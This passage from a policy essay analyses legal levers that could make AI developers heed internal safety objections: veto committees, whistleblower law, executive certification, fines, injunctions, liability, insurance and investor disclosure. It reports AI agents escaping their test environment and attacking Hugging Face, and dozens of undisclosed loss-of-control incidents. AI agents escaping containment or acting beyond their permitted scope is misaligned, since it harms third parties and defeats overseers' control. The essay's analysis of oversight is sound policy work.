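If Larkfield, the invented developer, had a framework that permitted a filter letting through 1 in 10 dangerous requests, a committee with these powers could still stop the launch without showing that anyone had broken a rule. Larkfield's managers also couldn't quietly abolish the committee. Neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone, and if OpenAI broke it, California could take the company to the San Francisco Superior Court. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, though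 still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The conditions don't oblige the committee to use its power, and there is no public record that it ever has. Fortune (2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and didn't mention the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the August slowdown to the Preparedness Framework. The committee may matter even if it never refuses a release, since managers who expect a refusal may fix a model before asking, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a committee that always agrees.

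The committee is also less independent than it sounds. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised to have at least two such directors within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

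In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The dispute wasn't about a particular model, but it showed that directors with undoubted legal authority can lose if staff and investors side with the chief executive. A committee that delays one launch by a few weeks asks much less of everyone, so its decision may be easier to defend.

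A committee also can't stop something it doesn't know about. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI spent weeks missing or ignoring signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

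Anthropic relies more on choosing the right directors than on a veto over a particular launch. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body but not a safety body.

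Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's must ignore those interests when making safety decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace directors who approved a reckless launch, but probably not before the launch.

### Can the law protect an internal veto?

The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity that needed something from them. They have no such leverage over Google, Meta or xAI. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar clause. A company could comply with either by writing that its chief executive makes every decision.

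European medicines law requires every manufacturer to have a "qualified person" with specified training and experience, who must certify each batch of a drug before the company may sell it. This person is often an employee whom the company can replace, but it still can't sell the batch without a qualified person's signature. A qualified person who certifies a bad batch can face suspension or professional discipline.

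An AI law could similarly require a named safety officer to sign off before a release or extensive internal use. It would have to stop the company from firing the officer for refusing to sign, perhaps by requiring the board's consent and a notice to the regulator for any dismissal. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a qualified person checks a batch against a specification that a regulator has already approved. An AI safety officer would often have to decide what is safe enough, with colleagues' bonuses depending on the answer.

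### Protecting the person who objects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise a safety objection, though it gives no one a veto. The protection applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the engineer who tests Larkfield's filter, but not a salesperson who overhears that the filter leaks. Contractors and outside evaluators would also be excluded, because the law covers only employees.

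The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The first ground matters more because a company can create a serious danger without breaking its own framework. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

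A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the company's outside auditors. These protections apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, even one trained with less than 10^26 operations, so they cover some models that the rest of the Act does not.

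Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. The company has to update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses at least every three months with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. If Larkfield's engineer used the channel on 1 September, the directors might not hear about the filter until after the launch on 1 October. Requiring companies to tell the board within days when a release is imminent would fix this.

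If Larkfield fired the engineer, the engineer would need to show only that the report contributed to the decision. Larkfield would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A judge could order Larkfield to reinstate the engineer while the case was pending, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

Rules like these have often disappointed the people they were meant to protect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, under a similar burden of proof. Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that in the first three years only 3.6% of employees who complained won at the first stage. Officials often read the law narrowly and decided that it did not cover the employee or the report. California's short definition of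 a covered employee is open to the same argument.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at 216 large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report that a company has cheated the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward, and an AI engineer may own shares that would lose value after a report. But a reward would attract weak claims, and the Attorney General's office would need people who could tell an alarming test result from an ordinary one.

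### Making an executive sign

An objection is easier to ignore when no specific person is accountable for ignoring it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Under an earlier draft, a false statement would have been perjury. SB 53 doesn't require an executive's signature.

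The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is again the main precedent for a signed certificate. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify with each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully.

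Many executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements. These can be mere paperwork, but they also give a manager who knows of a problem a reason to mention it before signing. At Larkfield, the chief executive might ask the head of testing to confirm in writing that the filter met its limit. The head of testing would then have to refuse, lie, or report the real figure.

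The evidence is mixed on whether requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts improved those accounts. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002 companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting estimates but more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives can honestly certify accounts that reflect such decisions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also brought in stricter audits, and the scandals that preceded it had frightened managers, so nobody knows how much of the change came from certification.

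The criminal penalty has also been hard to impose. Richard Scrushy, the head of the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive prosecuted under the certification rule. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to their part in a $2.7 billion fraud. Scrushy's lawyers said that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A rule that punishes executives only for statements they know are false can encourage them not to ask questions.

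For AI, a certificate would therefore work best if it covered facts the executive has to find out. A chief executive can't honestly swear that a model is safe, but can certify that the published test results are complete, that the company followed its framework, and that every unresolved objection from the safety team is attached. If the law required the certificate before release, Larkfield's chief executive couldn't sign it without reading the engineer's objection.

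### How large would a fine have to be?

A company that considers only money will follow a safety rule only if the expected fine is greater than the gain from breaking it. Suppose a new model will add $2 billion a year to a company's profits, and the company can release it four weeks early by skipping a safety step. The head start is worth $2 billion × 28 ÷ 365, or about $153 million. If the company puts the chance of enforcement at 20%, the fine must exceed $153 million ÷ 0.2, or about $767 million.

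The table compares this with the maximum fines. The EU figure assumes a company with $67 billion in yearly turnover, four times the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost at a 20% chance of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $200,000, then $600,000 |
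| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per day | $5.6 million for four weeks |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About $400 million |

Only the European fine is large enough to outweigh the head start. At its maximum of $2 billion, it would do so if the chance of paying it were above about 8%. However, the Commission rarely imposes the maximum, and it calculates that maximum from the previous year's turnover, which may be much lower than current turnover for a fast-growing company. The proposed American daily fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it, since it would total $28 million over four weeks.

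California's limit applies to each violation, so the total penalty could be much larger if a court counted many. In 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. Each of those violations was a separate misleading communication, such as a brochure. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, though, and releasing one model behind one leaky filter might count as only one.

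The state can set a smaller fine if it also takes away the profit. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Taking the $153 million alone would not deter the company, because with a 20% chance of losing it, the company still expects to keep four-fifths. If the state both takes the profit and imposes a fine, the fine needs to exceed about $614 million instead of $767 million.

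Raising the chance of enforcement has a larger effect. If a protected whistleblower or an embedded auditor raised it to 80%, a fine of $192 million would be enough. The FRONTIER Act might help because state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports, so more officials could notice a breach. Even so, $192 million is far more than any American fine in the table.

A four-week lead can be worth more than the four weeks of profit counted in the example if customers stay with whichever product they try first, and less if they would have waited. The example also leaves out the trust a company loses when the state sues it, and the fact that some managers obey the law because it is the law. But when the fine is under 1% of what the company gains, compliance depends almost entirely on these other motives.

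Executives weigh a launch differently when the penalty falls on them personally. A manager who expects a $5 million bonus for an early launch may care little about a fine the company pays, but would care a great deal about losing the bonus or being barred from the industry. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company in a suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and a court order.

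### Why a court order works differently

A rich company may decide to break a rule and pay the fine. An injunction is a judge's order to do or not do something. If Larkfield defied an injunction against releasing its model, a judge could hold it in contempt, impose fines that rose until it obeyed, and even jail the managers responsible.

A court order also makes enforcement more likely. Before a judge gets involved, Larkfield can hope that nobody will find out about the filter. Once an order forbids the launch, everyone knows what the company may not do, and it can't hide a product it is selling to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order would cost a company $10 million a day, or $280 million over four weeks. Unlike the American fines in the table, that fine would exceed the $153 million head start, and the company would almost certainly have to pay it.

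SB 53 provides for injunctions only when a company retaliates against a whistleblower. This may be why California didn't rely on it when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page instead cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law allows a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so each would have to commit about 153,000 violations for the total to reach $767 million. The state's more important request is for a court order making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger.

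The case shows how long legal action can take. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days in July. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in mid-November. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Attorney General accuses the company of refusing to provide full details of its incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

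A judge can act faster by granting a preliminary injunction before trial, after weighing the state's chance of winning against the harm the injunction would do. If a law expressly provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, California courts presume that denying one would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. The legislature could therefore strengthen SB 53 considerably by adding one sentence that lets the Attorney General seek an injunction. He might already be able to get one by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under the unfair competition law, but no court has decided this.

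Four advocacy groups are seeking a court order without the state. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and seeks no money. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, though California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to deal with the problem. The groups would also need to propose an order precise enough for a judge to enforce. An order to "develop AI safely" would be too vague, but a ban on running models with hacking ability on computers connected to the internet might be precise enough.

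### The safety file as evidence

People harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer's safety file may be the best evidence for either side.

In 1972, a Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. His lawyers showed the jury that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weak fuel tank and that repairs would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The tests badly hurt Ford's case because they proved that it knew about the danger when it sold the car.

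Larkfield's test log from 1 September could have the same effect after an attack. But if Larkfield had spent ten weeks repairing the filter, the file would help defend the company by showing that it looked for the danger, found it and dealt with it before the launch. A file in which engineers object and managers don't answer is the worst one for a company to bring to court. Florida's Attorney General already makes this kind of claim in the state's case against OpenAI, alleging that the company and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

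SB 53 may make such claims easier to win. Only the Attorney General can collect its penalties, but the Act leaves people's other legal rights intact. California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A large developer that breaks its framework also breaks SB 53, so victims could argue that the presumption applies. This would be harder if the framework were vague, because a violation would be harder to prove.

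Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries. If a terrorist made a weapon with help from Larkfield's model, a textbook and a friend, the company would argue that the attack would have happened anyway and that the terrorist was to blame. Liability is therefore a more credible threat when a company's own AI agents hack someone, because the agents leave logs and there is no human criminal for the company to blame.

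Lawyers may also advise engineers to write less. A memo that says "this filter is dangerously weak" would help a future plaintiff, so they may tell the engineer to discuss the problem by phone or send the memo to a lawyer, who can try to keep it confidential. Courts generally don't allow repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because they don't want to discourage repairs, but they give no similar protection to candid warnings written before an accident. A legal duty to run tests and keep the results limits a company's freedom to leave no record.

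### What directors must do

Directors can also be liable to their own company for failing to supervise it, and Delaware's courts have recently taken such claims more seriously. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. A shareholder claimed that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to tell the board about serious problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring risks central to the business, such as food safety at an ice cream company.

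Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim after the two 737 MAX crashes. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed it to proceed in 2021 because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsman for employees doing safety work.

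A frontier developer's board could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a side issue. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have more oversight on paper than Blue Bell did, and the courts require only a genuine effort. They don't hold directors liable for a bad decision made in good faith.

Directors face more legal risk if they ignore a clear warning that the company is breaking the law. SB 53 makes such warnings more likely by turning a breach of the company's framework into a breach of the law and requiring the company to show employees' anonymous reports to directors every quarter. A director who reads in September that Larkfield is about to break its own limit can't later claim not to have been warned. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that senior executives also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so the warning could expose Larkfield's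 head of product to liability too.

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Delaware lets investors in a listed company bring such a claim if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. But the claim would be hard to win, because the law protects any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it.

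### Insurance

Insurers paid the entire $237.5 million for the Boeing directors. Insurance can weaken liability in this way, but an insurer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s, when explosions were common, and could refuse to cover an unsafe one. An AI insurer could likewise charge Larkfield more until it repaired its filter, or require the repair as a condition of cover.

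Insurance can make company leaders heed a safety objection only if an insurer can estimate the risk and afford the loss. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Insurers also have hardly any data on frontier models, compared with decades of data on boilers. They are likely to cover ordinary losses, such as a customer's stolen data, and exclude the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

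US law requires nuclear operators to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion, so each operator has a financial interest in the others' safety. In exchange, the law limits what they can owe, which leaves the public with the risk of any damage above that limit. A similar fund for AI developers would give Anthropic a reason to worry about a weak filter at OpenAI, although five or six companies could contribute less than the owners of more than 90 reactors.

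### What a listed company tells investors

A company that sells shares to the public also becomes liable to investors for its safety claims. If the documents for the sale contain an important false statement, investors who bought the shares can recover losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they have to show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth. The sums involved can be much larger than a regulator's fine, because a 1% fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion costs investors $10 billion.

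Investors have recovered money over a company's safety statements. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that safety was its first priority and published a low accident rate. In 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, Massey's shares fell sharply, and investors sued. A judge let the claims proceed, and the case settled for $265 million.

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has warned investors about its own technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the S-1 filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings protect a company because investors can hardly claim later that they weren't told. But courts have held that it can be misleading to say a danger might happen when it already has. If Anthropic warned investors that a model might escape its controls while hiding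 an earlier escape, the warning could become part of the case against it.

Investors now read Anthropic's safety documents, and this may affect how it writes them. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a commitment to responsible development, because no sensible investor relies on such statements. A precise statement that a filter stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests carries far more legal risk if it's wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its filing, to sound like a normal company. A law that requires specific figures would stop companies from avoiding this liability by being vague.

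Suppose Larkfield is a listed company worth $100 billion, and its safety report falsely says that the filter meets the limit. If the truth came out and its shares fell by 5%, investors would lose $5 billion. Lawsuits usually recover only part of such a loss. If Larkfield had to pay a tenth of it, the bill would be $500 million, compared with the $200 million cost of waiting for the repair. Its managers would then have a financial reason to listen to the engineer if they thought there was more than a 40% chance that investors would find out.
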